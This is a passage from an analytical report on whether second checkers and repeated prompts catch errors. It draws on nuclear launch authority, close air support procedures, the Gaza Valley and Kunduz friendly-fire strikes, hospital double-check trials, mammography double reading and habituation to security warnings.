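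Wellerstein reports that William Perry, a former defence secretary, has confirmed that the secretary's role is mainly advisory and that a determined president could easily bypass it, although some people assume that the secretary must agree. A congressional hearing in November 2017 considered whether the head of Strategic Command, which would carry out the order, could refuse it. Wellerstein did not find the testimony reassuring. As he reads it, the military treated refusal as a matter for the laws of war and had no formal procedure for dealing with a president who insisted.

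He also thinks it is a mistake to picture only a president who has gone mad. An officer might refuse an absurd order in peacetime, but a poor decision that belligerent advisers encouraged in a real crisis could look reasonable to the people receiving it. Many of them might think it unwise and still feel bound to carry it out.

A formal alternative would require a second official to agree before an order became valid. Wellerstein raises the possibility of requiring two civilians to agree. This would extend the two-person rule to the decision itself, and the second official, unlike a missile officer, would have to judge whether the attack was wise. Supporters of sole authority object to this idea on several grounds.

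The most practical of these objections is that a president who believes missiles are on their way may have only minutes to respond before they destroy American weapons. Perry and the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair have argued that the United States should be confident that it can absorb a first strike and then retaliate. Wellerstein accepts that time pressure is a serious concern, particularly for countries such as India and Pakistan. But the objection is much weaker when no attack is under way, which is also when a president is most likely to order a strike that nobody else thinks necessary. A requirement that applied only to starting a nuclear war would avoid most of the problem.

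Requiring two people to agree could also weaken deterrence, because an enemy might hope to prevent retaliation by killing one of them, or might doubt that they would agree. Wellerstein suggests that the system could revert to a single decision-maker in circumstances defined beforehand. Another option, based on the way shared keys work, is to require the president to get the agreement of any one of several named officials. The death of one official would then matter less, but a president could also go down the list until someone agreed.

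Supporters of sole authority also defend it as a form of civilian control. In the early Cold War, officials saw the president as a restraint on generals who might be too ready to use nuclear weapons, and Wellerstein thinks this view was probably right, at least through the 1960s. But requiring a second civilian to agree would also keep the decision under civilian control. He adds that relying on a general to refuse a bad order is less consistent with that principle, since it gives the military a veto over an elected president.

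The last argument is that one person must make a decision this grave, just as a ship needs one captain. Wellerstein traces the comparison to Plato, who used it to argue for dictatorship, and notes that there are many ways to run a state.

The law doesn't clearly settle the matter. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 lets the president transfer weapons from civilian to military custody, but Wellerstein points out that this is different from deciding to use them. The Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief and gives Congress the power to declare war.

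A second official would help only if willing to disagree. The president can dismiss cabinet members, so a president could replace a defence secretary who refused with a deputy who would agree. Congress could reduce this risk by naming someone the president cannot remove, such as the Speaker of the House, but that person would be less likely to have followed the crisis closely and might be harder to reach in the few minutes available.

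## How do a ground controller and an aircrew clear a strike together?

Close air support is an attack by aircraft on enemies so near friendly troops that each attack has to be coordinated with their actions. Of all conventional strikes, it comes closest to a two-person rule. Unlike missile officers, who check only where an order came from, the people who clear a close air support strike also have to agree on the target. They do this mostly by radio, often at night, and may be several kilometres apart.

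### Who decides what

A joint terminal attack controller (JTAC) is a qualified person, usually on the ground with the troops, who tells aircrews when they may release weapons. The 2003 edition of the U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual, *Joint Publication 3-09.3*, defined the position. NATO's *ATP-3.3.2.2* (2022) uses the same title in place of the older "forward air controller". The U.S. Air Force's *Joint Terminal Attack Controller (JTAC) Training Program* (2023) sets minimum standards for its controllers.

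Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Close Air Support* (2014), a later edition of the same manual, the commander of the supported troops sets the priority of targets, the effect wanted and the timing. The controller turns that decision into instructions for the aircrew, then gives or withholds clearance to release the weapon. The aircrew release it, but they can refuse if the target doesn't match its description or if they think they might hit friendly troops. Anyone involved who sees a danger can call for an abort.

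An attack therefore normally needs three people's consent, though the three may not have separate views of the target.

Brady (2020), a military officer, argues that these procedures exist to reduce the risk of killing friendly troops. He thinks only some close air support missions need as much control as crews typically apply, and that confusion about this would cause serious trouble in a war against an equally strong enemy.

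### One attack from check-in to release

Suppose a patrol comes under fire from a machine gun on a truck, and the patrol's commander asks for an air strike. When an aircraft arrives, its crew check in with the controller and report their weapons, their sensors and how long they can stay. The crew and controller agree on an abort code, which lets the crew confirm that a call to abort is genuine. The controller then describes the threats and gives the positions of friendly troops.

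Next the controller states the type of control, explained below, and the method of attack. In a "bomb on target" attack, the crew must find the target themselves before releasing. In a "bomb on coordinate" attack, they can release on a grid reference without seeing the target.

The controller then reads out the nine-line brief, a set of facts in a fixed order that helps the crew notice a missing item and write the details down quickly.

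| Line | What it gives | Example for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Starting point, heading and distance to the target | "From the overhead", if the aircraft is already circling above |
| 4 | Height of the target above sea level | 4,100 feet |
| 5 | Description of the target | Truck with machine gun |
| 6 | Location of the target | A ten-digit grid reference, precise to one metre |
| 7 | How someone will mark the target | Smoke |
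| 8 | Direction and distance of the nearest friendly troops | South, 600 metres |
| 9 | Which way the aircraft leaves | Back to its orbit |

The controller may add restrictions, such as a required direction of attack. The crew read the critical items back, and the controller compares them with the original. A US Air Force tactics manual in use in 2014 required a readback of lines 4 and 6 and any restrictions. The special instructions for Afghanistan added the type of weapon, the rules of engagement and line 8. With guided bombs, the crew may also read back the coordinates from the weapon system after typing them in, which can expose a typing error.

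A readback checks whether the crew heard what the controller said, so it doesn't catch the controller's own mistakes. If the controller says 600 metres when the patrol is 200 metres away, the crew will correctly read back 600.

The controller and crew then check that they are looking at the same truck, a step called correlation. The controller may guide the crew's eyes from a large landmark to smaller ones, such as from a river to a bridge and then to a wall beside the truck. Some controllers can also watch live video from the aircraft's camera, which makes correlation faster, but a controller who relies on it sees only what the crew see.

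When the aircraft turns to attack, the crew call "in" and give their direction. If the direction is right and nothing has changed, the controller answers "cleared hot", which permits weapon release on that pass. "Continue" lets the aircraft keep approaching without permission to release, and "abort" ends the attack. If the controller says nothing, the crew should hold fire, whereas silence led to an attack in Trabucco's hypothetical drone case.

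### Types 1, 2 and 3

American doctrine divides control into three types, according to what the controller must see and how many attacks one clearance covers. In March 2025 the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy* listed the close air support manual as current, with online access limited to holders of a military access card. The descriptions below follow the public editions, the latest of which appears to date from 2019.

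Under Type 1 control, the controller must see both the attacking aircraft and the target, and clears each attack separately. Seeing the aircraft helps the controller judge whether it is pointing at the truck or at the patrol.

Under Type 2, the controller still clears each attack but cannot see the aircraft at release, the target, or both. The controller must rely on another source, such as an observer with a better view or the aircraft's own video. These sources differ as checks because an observer may notice something the crew have missed, while the video shows the controller the same picture the crew see.

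Type 3 lets one clearance cover several attacks in a single engagement, within limits the controller sets. The controller might allow a crew to attack any armed truck on a particular stretch of road for ten minutes, but only from the south. The controller says "cleared to engage", and the crew report when they start and finish. The controller can still call an abort but no longer approves each target, so the crew have to decide whether each new truck fits the description.

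### The Gaza Valley, 9 June 2014

On the evening of 9 June 2014, American special forces and Afghan soldiers were waiting for helicopters in the Gaza Valley in Zabul province, Afghanistan. They had spent the day searching the area before an election. A B-1B bomber circled about five miles away, roughly 12,000 feet above the ground. U.S. Central Command's *Investigation Report of the Fixed Wing Close Air Support Airstrike* (2014) reconstructs what followed from radio exchanges, interviews and video from the aircraft's targeting pod, a camera and laser unit that the crew use to find and track targets.

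At 19:49 the controller, who was more than a kilometre away with the ground commander, told the bomber crew that a small group in the valley was under fire. The group's leader, Staff Sergeant Jason McDonald, sent a team up a nearby ridge to get some of his men out of the low ground. One man's radio had a dead battery and another's transmit button was broken, so McDonald sent a soldier up as a link. Word of the move went out over the ground force's internal radio, but the people running the operation did not share it effectively.

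The controller asked the crew to search for gunmen 500 metres south-west of the group. They found nothing there, but saw muzzle flashes on top of the ridge, about 150 metres from the group's last reported position. The flashes came from McDonald's own men, who were firing at suspected enemy positions to the west.

The controller told the crew that only friendly troops were marked by infrared strobes, so anyone else at that spot was an enemy. Soldiers wear these small flashing lights so that people with night-vision equipment can recognise them. At 20:00 he asked whether the crew could see any strobes in their sensor, and the officer operating the pod said no.

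The pod could not detect the strobes because they emitted light at wavelengths of 0.81 to 0.91 microns, and it could detect infrared markers only between 3.3 and 5.0 microns. At least one man on the ridge, Staff Sergeant Scott Studenmund, had a working strobe on his helmet, and several soldiers in the valley saw it. The pilot flying the bomber also searched with hand-held night-vision goggles, but these could pick up a strobe from at most 7,000 metres, and the aircraft was more than 8,000 metres away.

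All four crew members and the controller wrongly believed that the pod could see strobes, as did other aviators, other controllers and many ground units. U.S. Central Command found that the relevant publications did not address this limit.

At 20:01 the controller read the nine-line brief. He gave the position of the nearest friendly troops as 300 metres west of the target, although their last reported position was about 140 metres south-east of it. The pod's screen in the aircraft was still showing that last reported position. The controller later called his figure a mistake.

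The figure mattered because an attack very close to friendly troops, known as "danger close", needed the ground commander's initials. One participant told investigators that the threshold was 300 metres, but he believed it could shrink to 100 if the troops lay flat or took cover. Nobody declared the attack danger close. The correct distance of 140 metres should have triggered the request for initials, though someone who believed the threshold could shrink might still have skipped it.

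On the recording, investigators also could not hear the controller state a type of control or a method of attack. He gave a separate clearance from a distance, which would fit Type 2 control. The crew began their first pass as a bomb-on-coordinate attack before they realised it was supposed to be bomb on target. They did not read back the restriction on their direction of attack, although the instructions for Afghanistan required it.

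At 20:07 the crew asked the controller to confirm that friendly troops were still 300 metres west. He replied that they all were, with their strobes on, and that he needed the aircraft to attack. Investigators inferred that the crew member who asked had sensed something wrong with the distances, but he did not press the point.

The bomber then made three passes without releasing. On the first two, the crew had trouble with the attack method and the bomb settings, and on the third they could not reach the controller for clearance. At 20:17 the controller asked a second aircraft to relay messages. He gave its crew the same wrong position for the friendly troops, and they read it back correctly.

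The bomber's readback contained an error. A crew member had mistyped part of the target's coordinates, which moved one bomb's aim point by about eight metres. The controller did not notice until investigators told him. The error probably made no difference to the outcome, but a readback is supposed to catch this kind of mistake.

At 20:20 the crew called "in", and the second aircraft passed on the reply, "cleared hot". Two bombs hit the ridge and killed five American soldiers and one Afghan soldier. McDonald was among the dead. He had apparently climbed up to join his men while the bomber was making its failed passes.

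### Two consents that rested on one belief

The controller asked about strobes to find out whether the men on the ridge were friendly. The pod would have shown no strobes either way, so the answer gave no information about who they were.

Suppose, for illustration, that the controller began with a 20 per cent suspicion that the men were friendly. If the pod could detect a strobe nine times out of ten, a report of no strobes should have reduced this to about 2 per cent, or (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8). Because the pod could never detect one, the chance should have stayed at 20 per cent, yet the check made the controller and crew more confident that the men were not friendly.

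Asking the crew directly about the equipment would not have exposed the error either. About three minutes after the bombs landed, as reports came in that they had hit near friendly troops, the controller asked whether the crew's sensor could pick up infrared strobes, and the crew said it could.

The controller and crew also relied on each other for facts that neither had verified. The controller identified the target from the crew's report and an intermittent video feed from the same pod the crew was using, so both identifications could fail for the same reason. The crew took the position of the friendly troops from the controller. The ground commander approved the strike because McDonald reported intermittently by radio that his group was still under fire. U.S. Central Command concluded that the commander reasonably believed his troops were under attack, but that the pod alone could not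 establish with reasonable certainty that the men on the ridge were enemies.

The crew could also have noticed that the position in the brief conflicted with the one on their screen. They sketched the new position by hand on a card instead of entering it in their mapping software. Neither the controller nor the commander marked the target and the group's last known position on a map. Someone could have asked McDonald's group where all its men were. The only other aircraft overhead when the shooting began had left the area to make room for the bomber.

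Investigators concluded that the team could have avoided the deaths by following standard procedures and communicating effectively. The record supports much of this, since a correct line 8 in the nine-line brief would have shown the crew that friendly troops were very close. But it would still have placed those troops in the valley, when some had moved to the ridge. To save them, the crew needed to know either about that move or that the pod could not detect their strobes, and the brief has no line for a sensor's limits.

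Several other circumstances made a challenge less likely. The controller was on his first mission with this special forces team, which had not held a full rehearsal. One participant had not dropped a bomb on any of his 21 previous missions. Investigators also thought repeated reports of "effective fire" had created a false sense of urgency. They found no official definition of the phrase, though soldiers commonly used it to justify action in self-defence.

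The bomber took about 21 minutes to make its four passes and drop the bombs, and it is unclear whether anyone was still shooting at the group by the end. The accidental delay gave the controller and crew far more time than most deliberate pauses would, but they used it to deal with radios and bomb settings, and nobody reassessed the target.

On 21 June, less than two weeks after the strike, the Air Force corrected the shared false belief more directly by sending all aircrew a notice about what their equipment could and could not use to identify friendly troops.

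### Kunduz, 3 October 2015

In the Gaza Valley, the main check could not have revealed the crew's mistake. In Kunduz, a city in northern Afghanistan, another crew had evidence against their own judgment but wrongly rejected it.

An American AC-130 gunship, a large aircraft with heavy guns mounted along one side, fired on a hospital for about half an hour. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity that ran the hospital, counted 42 dead. The crew believed they were attacking a government building about 400 metres away, which the Taliban had seized.

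The American military's own inquiry, released in April 2016, found that the crew had received the correct coordinates for the government building. But they had moved much further away because they thought someone had fired a missile at them, and from that distance their targeting system pointed to an open field. They looked for a nearby building that matched the description they had received by radio and chose the hospital. Neither the ground commander nor the controller could see either building.

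When the gunship later moved closer, its system pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept to the physical description. The controller's clearance could not correct them, because he was clearing an attack on a different building from the one they were aiming at. About a minute before firing, the crew sent their headquarters the hospital's coordinates. The hospital was on a list of places that American forces were not to strike, but the headquarters staff did not recognize the match in time.

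The two errors therefore compounded each other, though they might have cancelled out in a slower attack. The headquarters had the right information but very little time to use it, while the controller had time to ask questions but could not see the target.

### How often do these checks stop a wrong strike?

No public figures appear to exist on how often a readback or an aircrew's refusal has prevented a wrong strike. A crew that corrects a grid reference over the radio has little reason to report it, because the procedure worked as intended.

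Records of aborted attacks alone would not answer the question. In the Gaza Valley, three passes ended without a release for technical reasons, not because of doubt about the target, but a count of them might suggest caution. Crews also break off attacks because of weather, other aircraft or a lost radio link.

NATO's standard for controller training programmes already includes a close air support log and an evaluation form. A log could record whether each readback contained an error, who noticed it, and why a crew refused to attack. But even good records would miss errors that nobody noticed at the time, such as the eight-metre error that investigators later found.

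Training would allow a better test. An instructor could give a false position for friendly troops in a practice attack, while the crew's screen still showed the true one, and count how many crews objected. A second group of crews could hear the false position from two people instead of one, to see whether that made them less willing to challenge it. No armed force seems to have published results from such a test.

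## Does a second checker catch the first person's mistakes?

Researchers have directly tested whether a second checker catches mistakes in hospitals. Many hospitals require a second nurse to verify the drug, the dose and the patient before the first nurse gives certain drugs. Researchers have watched thousands of these checks on wards and, in simulations, planted errors and counted how many the nurses found.

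In an independent check, each nurse works through the order, the calculation and the syringe without knowing the other's answer. In a primed check, the second nurse already knows the first nurse's answer. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the US Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), gives the example of a nurse who holds up a syringe, tells a colleague it contains five units of insulin and asks for a check. The colleague now expects to see five units.

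### Checks on a real ward

In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) argues that hospitals should stop making double checks compulsory. She directs a health research centre at Macquarie University in Sydney and bases her argument mainly on two studies she led.

In the earlier study, published in 2021, trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a Sydney children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer then compared each dose with the patient's chart, without knowing which doses a second nurse had checked.

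Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses and explained step by step how to do one. Nurses did an independent check for 36 of them (1.0 per cent), a primed check for 92.5 per cent, and an incomplete check or none for the rest. They nearly always brought in a second person but almost never kept the two judgements separate.

The double-checked doses had 72 errors per 100, and the others had 71. These rates are high because the team counted any departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, apart from timing errors. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds ratio was 0.89 (below 1 means errors were less likely with a check). The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.21, so the data are consistent with a moderate benefit, no benefit or a slight harm. Only 231 doses lacked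 a full check, so the comparison group was small. The study is good evidence that primed checks do not have a large benefit, but it could not test independent checks.

Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, not counting the time spent finding that nurse.

For the other 1,577 doses, mostly lower-risk drugs such as creams and vitamins, a double check was optional. Nurses chose to do one for 416 of them, and here the result was better. Checked doses had 29 errors per 100, against 37 for unchecked ones, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95). Only seven of these checks were independent, so independence cannot explain the difference.

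One possible explanation is that a nurse who asks for a check has a particular doubt, so the colleague looks harder. Another is selection, because nurses were more likely to choose a check when they were not doing something else, and a nurse with time for an optional check may also have had time to prepare the dose carefully. The team adjusted for 13 recorded characteristics but could not record how careful each nurse was being. Selection could also have hidden part of the benefit, because nurses may ask for help with harder doses.

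If the checks caused the whole difference, they prevented eight errors per 100 doses. Checks took an average of 5.5 minutes for drugs not given into a vein, so preventing one error would have taken about 69 minutes of a second nurse's time. The compulsory checks took longer and had no measurable effect.

### Planted errors

Westbrook's team published a randomised trial of independent checks in March 2026. The 82 nurses, from two children's hospitals, worked in pairs through two-hour simulations in which the researchers had planted errors. Each pair checked doses both alone and independently as a pair, in random order. The nurses had 640 chances to detect an error across 1,160 doses.

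Independent double checks caught 77.7 per cent of the errors, compared with 66.3 per cent for single checks. After adjustment for other differences, the detection rate was 11 per cent higher with two nurses (ratio 1.11, interval 1.01 to 1.21). The double check added about five minutes to each set of medications.

The average hides a sharp division by experience.

| Nurses | Single check | Independent double check |
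|---|---|---|
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% |

Experienced nurses benefited greatly from the second check. For newer nurses, the adjusted figures showed no real difference with or without it. When nurses worked alone, the newer ones did better than the experienced ones, a difference Westbrook reports as significant.

The team attributes part of this pattern to social loafing, the tendency of people to put less effort into a task they share. To measure it, they compared how many errors each nurse caught alone and as the first checker of a pair. Newer nurses caught 26 per cent more errors when alone. Westbrook writes in her 2026 article that nurses were 10 per cent less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs. That figure must describe each nurse's own performance, because the pairs together caught more errors than single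 nurses did.

### Why two checks caught 78 per cent and not 89

If two nurses each catch 66.3 per cent of errors and their failures are unrelated, both will miss about 11.4 per cent of errors (0.337 × 0.337). The pair should therefore catch 88.6 per cent, but they actually caught 77.7 per cent.

Nurses checking alone missed 33.7 per cent of errors, and pairs missed 22.3 per cent. If the first nurse in a pair performed as well as a nurse working alone, the second caught only about a third of the errors the first had missed, although nurses working alone caught about two-thirds of all errors.

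Reduced effort is one cause of the gap. If each nurse in a pair is a tenth less likely to catch an error, as Westbrook's figure suggests, each catches 59.7 per cent of errors and the pair should catch 83.7 per cent, which accounts for a little under half of the gap.

Another cause is that some errors are harder to see than others, and both people tend to miss the hard ones. Suppose that half of the errors are easy, so that a nurse catches 95 per cent of them, and half are hard, so that a nurse catches 37.6 per cent. The average is still 66.3 per cent. Two nurses working separately and trying as hard as ever would catch nearly all of the easy errors but only 61 per cent of the hard ones, or 80.4 per cent overall. In general, the share of errors that both miss equals the square of the average miss rate plus the variance in the miss rate from one error to another.

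The third cause is shared information and assumptions. The trial kept the nurses from telling each other their answers, but they presumably read the same order and the same labels, and each knew that a competent colleague was doing the same job. If the second nurse's result repeated the first's for half of the errors and was independent for the other half, she would miss (1 + 0.337) / 2, or about 67 per cent, of what the first nurse missed, and the pair would catch 77.5 per cent of all errors.

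| Assumption | Errors the pair should catch |
|---|---|
| Failures are unrelated | 88.6% |
| Each nurse is a tenth less likely to catch an error | 83.7% |
| Half of the errors are easy and half are hard | 80.4% |
| The second result repeats the first half of the time | 77.5% |
| What the trial found | 77.7% |

The close match in the last two rows doesn't prove that nurses copy each other half of the time, because some mixture of reduced effort and hard errors would fit equally well. The results by experience are more informative. If the nurses in each pair had similar experience, which was not necessarily so, and missed errors independently, experienced pairs would catch 86.5 per cent of errors and newer pairs 92.7 per cent. Experienced nurses caught 82.5 per cent, and newer nurses caught 67.0 per cent. Hard errors should affect both groups, so most of the newer nurses' shortfall probably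 comes from how they behave when someone else is checking too.

### Older trials and the reviews

An earlier trial found a bigger but much less certain effect. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) reported on 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses who treated a simulated patient. The researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong vial. In the group that had to double-check, 33 per cent of pairs found the dose error, compared with 9 per cent in the single-check group. All of the double-checking pairs found the wrong vial, compared with 54 per cent of the single-checking pairs.

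The numbers are small, however. Seven pairs found the dose error in one group and two in the other, and the odds ratio of 5.0 has an interval from 0.9 to nearly 28. The double-check group also gave insulin, which nurses may treat with more care whatever the rules require, while the single-check group gave midazolam, a sedative. A few second nurses made matters worse by reassuring a colleague who had rightly sensed a problem, or by hurrying her.

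A nurse can spot one of the planted errors, the wrong vial, by comparing its label with the order. To spot the other, the wrong dose, she has to work out what a patient of that weight should receive. Pfeiffer (2020) defines a check as a comparison of information from two or more sources and distinguishes it from critical thinking, which the dose error required. Two-thirds of the double-checking pairs missed the dose error.

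The standard review of this research is *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), led by Alain Koyama. His team found 13 usable studies and rated three as good. In one, on Finnish adult wards, double-checked doses had much lower odds of error (odds ratio 0.44). Koyama counted another, the trial by Douglass and colleagues, as showing no significant association. The third measured only how often nurses followed the rule. Koyama concluded that there was not enough evidence to show that double checking prevents errors or harm.

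Some of the weaker studies show how easily a study's method can bias its result. One trial of insulin injections counted errors from anonymous self-reports in the double-check group but from medical records in the single-check group. Nurses do not report every error, so double checks looked better than they were.

ISMP reads the same body of work more favourably. It cites studies in which a second person caught up to 95 per cent of errors, and calculates that this would cut an error rate of 10 per cent to 0.5 per cent. But those high figures come from pharmacies, where the checker compares a finished product with a written order. ISMP also lists a ward simulation in which second nurses caught 15 per cent of wrong-patient errors with a general checklist and 80 per cent with one that prompted them to verify the patient's identity. Westbrook's team argued in 2021 that the evidence did not support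 ISMP's claim that checks are worth the time, although ISMP recommends them only for a few high-risk tasks.

Emergencies are a closer parallel to combat, and the one study of them in this report is discouraging. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double check. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the two nurses checked the incorrect step and did not notice the error. The study may understate how often double checks work, because errors that a pair caught and corrected might not have been counted.

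Removing the checks does not seem to have caused obvious harm where hospitals have tried it. Westbrook cites an American children's intensive care unit that dropped its compulsory double checks and followed 4,417 patients over 40 months. Errors, deaths and length of stay did not rise. The study counted only errors that staff reported, so it could have missed small changes. Bradford Teaching Hospitals' *SAM-I Work Package 3 Research Protocol* (June 2026) sets out a British study of whether hospitals can feasibly withdraw unnecessary double checks.

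Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and warned that a record of a completed double check does not show that the second nurse checked independently, or thought about it. This problem affects all of the evidence above. In one British children's hospital, nurses completed most steps of the procedure more than 90 per cent of the time, but they independently checked the dose calculation, where a second person would seem most useful, in fewer than a third of cases.

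### Two readers for one X-ray

Unlike the ward studies, breast cancer screening provides a very large number of cases and a reliable way to find out later who was right. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram (a breast X-ray) and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a panel decides.

A second reader who hasn't seen the first reader's decision does find more cancers. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms. The first readers found 616 cancers, and the second readers found another 82, an increase of 13 per cent. To find them, the second readers recalled 612 extra women. Of these recalls, 530 were false alarms, or about six and a half for each additional cancer.

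In English breast screening, the reporting systems let the second reader see the first reader's result. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* compared blinded and unblinded reading in data on 1,119,191 women. When the first reader recalled a woman, an unblinded second reader was more likely than a blinded one to recall her too. This is the effect of priming in a working service, measured in a far larger sample than any ward study has used. Blinding slightly reduced recalls (odds ratio 0.923), probably because more disagreements went to a third reader, and slightly raised the share of recalled women who turned out to have cancer (22.1 per cent against 20.6). The number of cancers found did not clearly change.

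Even readers who work separately can miss the same cancers, because they look at the same image. In Germany, two radiologists read every mammogram independently, but screening still detected only about 70 per cent of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Some cancers barely show on the X-ray, and another reader does little to catch those.

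Recent trials have replaced one of the readers with software. The largest, a Swedish trial called MASAI, randomly assigned 105,915 women either to the usual double reading or to a system in which software scored each mammogram. One radiologist read the low- and medium-scoring images and two read the high-scoring ones, and the radiologists could see the software's findings. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the software group had 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading, with 44 per cent less reading work. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that cancers appearing between screenings, the best sign of what the readers missed, were 12 per cent less common with the software, but that difference was not statistically significant.

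In another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus the software detected at least as many cancers as two radiologists.

These results suggest that a second checker helps most when they miss different cases from the first. Software and a radiologist probably overlook different things, which would explain why a mixed pair can match two specialists. MASAI does not isolate this effect, because it also used the software to choose which images got a second human reader. It also does not show that priming is harmless, because it did not compare radiologists who saw the software's findings with radiologists who did not.

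### What carries over to a weapons crew

When a drone's pilot and sensor operator both look at a truck before firing, they are like two radiologists reading the same X-ray. Their check is weaker in one respect, because they talk to each other. If the sensor operator says the truck has a gun on it, that primes the pilot to see one, much as the nurse with the insulin primed her colleague. The controller and the bomber crew primed each other in this way in the Gaza Valley.

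ISMP distinguishes errors that arise within one person, such as a slip in arithmetic, from errors caused by conditions that affect both people, such as a badly designed label. A second person rarely makes the same arithmetic slip but often misreads the same label. On this reasoning, a second crew member should be good at catching a mistyped coordinate or a wrong weapon selection, but poor at catching a misidentification caused by a blurred picture. Under Pfeiffer's definition, a second look at the same video is hardly a check, whereas comparing it with a report from troops who see the truck from another side would be one. This evidence applies well to weapon crews because it concerns the information people have rather than the job they do.

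The effect of rank probably carries over too, though this is less certain. In studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, some junior nurses were reluctant to challenge senior ones, and ISMP lists deference to authority among the common reasons checks fail. Military rank is more formal than seniority on a ward, and in U.S. Air Force drone crews the pilot is usually an officer and the sensor operator is usually enlisted. But aircrews train together to speak up, and anyone involved in a close air support attack can call an abort, while nurses have no single word that stops everything. Still, the trial's result on newer nurses suggests that a new sensor operator who spots errors well alone may spot fewer beside an experienced pilot.

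The hospital percentages should not carry over to weapon release. In the 2026 trial, the researchers planted more than one error for every two doses, and nurses who keep finding errors keep looking for them. Wrong targets are presumably much rarer. Mammograms are a better guide, since readers find cancer in only about seven women in 1,000 and a blind second reader still helps. But radiologists eventually learn from biopsies and later screenings which of their judgements were wrong. A drone crew may never learn who was in the truck they hit, so a pair who have grown careless may not find out.

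The consequences of a second checker's false alarm also differ, since it leads to another test in radiology but can let an enemy vehicle escape in a combat crew.

Suppose a second crew member did as well as the second nurses in the trial, who raised the share of errors caught by 11.4 percentage points. If one proposed attack in fifty is wrong and the extra check takes 30 seconds, the delay per additional error caught is 30 / (0.02 × 0.114) seconds, or a little over three and a half hours spread across about 440 attacks. That delay would matter little if the target were a parked truck. If both people watched the same video feed, the gain would probably be well below 11.4 points for misidentified targets, and the delay per error caught would rise in proportion.

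## Do people still read a prompt they have confirmed many times?

A consent switch or on-screen prompt relies on the same operator looking again, perhaps for the thousandth time, rather than on a second person. Most of the research on whether people do look again comes from computer security, where users see similar warnings repeatedly.

### Habituation and the decision to ignore

An operator may stop reading a prompt without meaning to, or may decide that reading it isn't worth the effort. The involuntary process is called habituation, in which attention to a signal falls as it is repeated without consequence. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains that the brain builds a model of a warning when people first see it, then automatically compares the warning with that model each time they see it again. If the two match, the response weakens. If the warning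 looks different, attention returns. Attention also partly recovers after a rest, because the model fades.

Habit is different from habituation, as Vance and colleagues point out in an appendix. It is a learned sequence of actions that a cue sets off, like the capture slips described earlier. An operator may well have both problems, barely taking in the prompt and confirming it automatically.

An officer who skips prompts on purpose can start reading them when given a reason, such as a commander's warning that the software has been proposing bad targets. A habituated officer may intend to read them and still not take them in. Because people habituate without being aware of it, asking operators whether they still read a prompt is a poor way to find out.

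### When ignoring a prompt makes sense

Suppose a prompt appears before every action, and one prompt in 1,000 marks a real error. About 61 per cent of users (0.999⁵⁰⁰) will meet no real error in their first 500 prompts, and more than a third will meet none in their first 1,000. Their experience suggests that reading the prompts is wasted effort.

The time spent reading may indeed be wasted. If one prompt in 1,000 contains an error, and reading takes five seconds and always reveals it, people spend 5,000 seconds, or 83 minutes, reading for each error they catch. If an error takes ten minutes to fix, someone who never reads saves more than an hour per error. In the terms used earlier, reading is worthwhile if the harm from an error is greater than *t* / (*p* × *c*), the delay per error caught.

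For a missile, the same calculation favours reading the prompt, since few people would think 83 minutes too long to spend preventing a wrongful death, unless the delay itself put lives at risk. But the operator spends the time and somebody else suffers the harm, so the operator may be tempted to skip the prompt even when the time saved isn't worth the harm. Operators who don't read the prompts also can't learn which ones pointed to a real error unless the harm becomes visible later, so they might never know if the error rate rose from one in 1,000 to one in 50.

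Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, apply this reasoning to web browsers. They cite earlier research in which a fifth of the thousand most popular secure websites triggered false warnings because they were misconfigured. Clicking through a false warning is safe and sensible, but it may teach people to click through real ones too.

### Five days in a brain scanner

Vance and colleagues ran two experiments, one on attention and one on behaviour. In the first, 15 people aged 19 to 29 lay in a brain scanner for about half an hour at the same time each day of a working week, while a camera tracked their eyes. Each day they saw 260 images for three seconds each and rated their severity.

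The images included 40 computer security warnings, each shown four times a day. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest varied, with a symbol added, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. The researchers also showed ordinary software screens, some of them new each day, to separate habituation from tiredness.

As a warning was repeated, activity fell in the parts of the brain that process images, and people's eyes paused on it fewer times. The average number of these pauses, called fixations, fell from 9.1 per image on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth, a drop of about a fifth. Within a day, each repetition reduced fixations by about 0.31 for an unchanging warning and about 0.20 for a varied one.

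People regained overnight only about half of the attention they had lost during a day of repeated warnings. By the fifth day, the brain scans no longer showed a clear recovery. Varying the warnings did not make the overnight recovery stronger.

The experiment has limits. Few people see 260 images like these in half an hour, and someone who looks less at a familiar warning may still respond to it correctly.

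### Three weeks with an app store

The second experiment measured what people did. The researchers built an app store for Android phones and told students that an unrelated company ran it. Every weekday for three weeks, each student chose three apps from a list of ten, installed them and ranked them. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested.

Some of these permissions were harmless, such as setting an alarm, but four were dangerous: charging purchases to the user's credit card, deleting photos, recording sound at any time, and selling browsing data. The researchers told the students to refuse any app that requested one of these four and tested them on the list beforehand. They also warned the students that they could lose course credit for reviewing too many dangerous apps.

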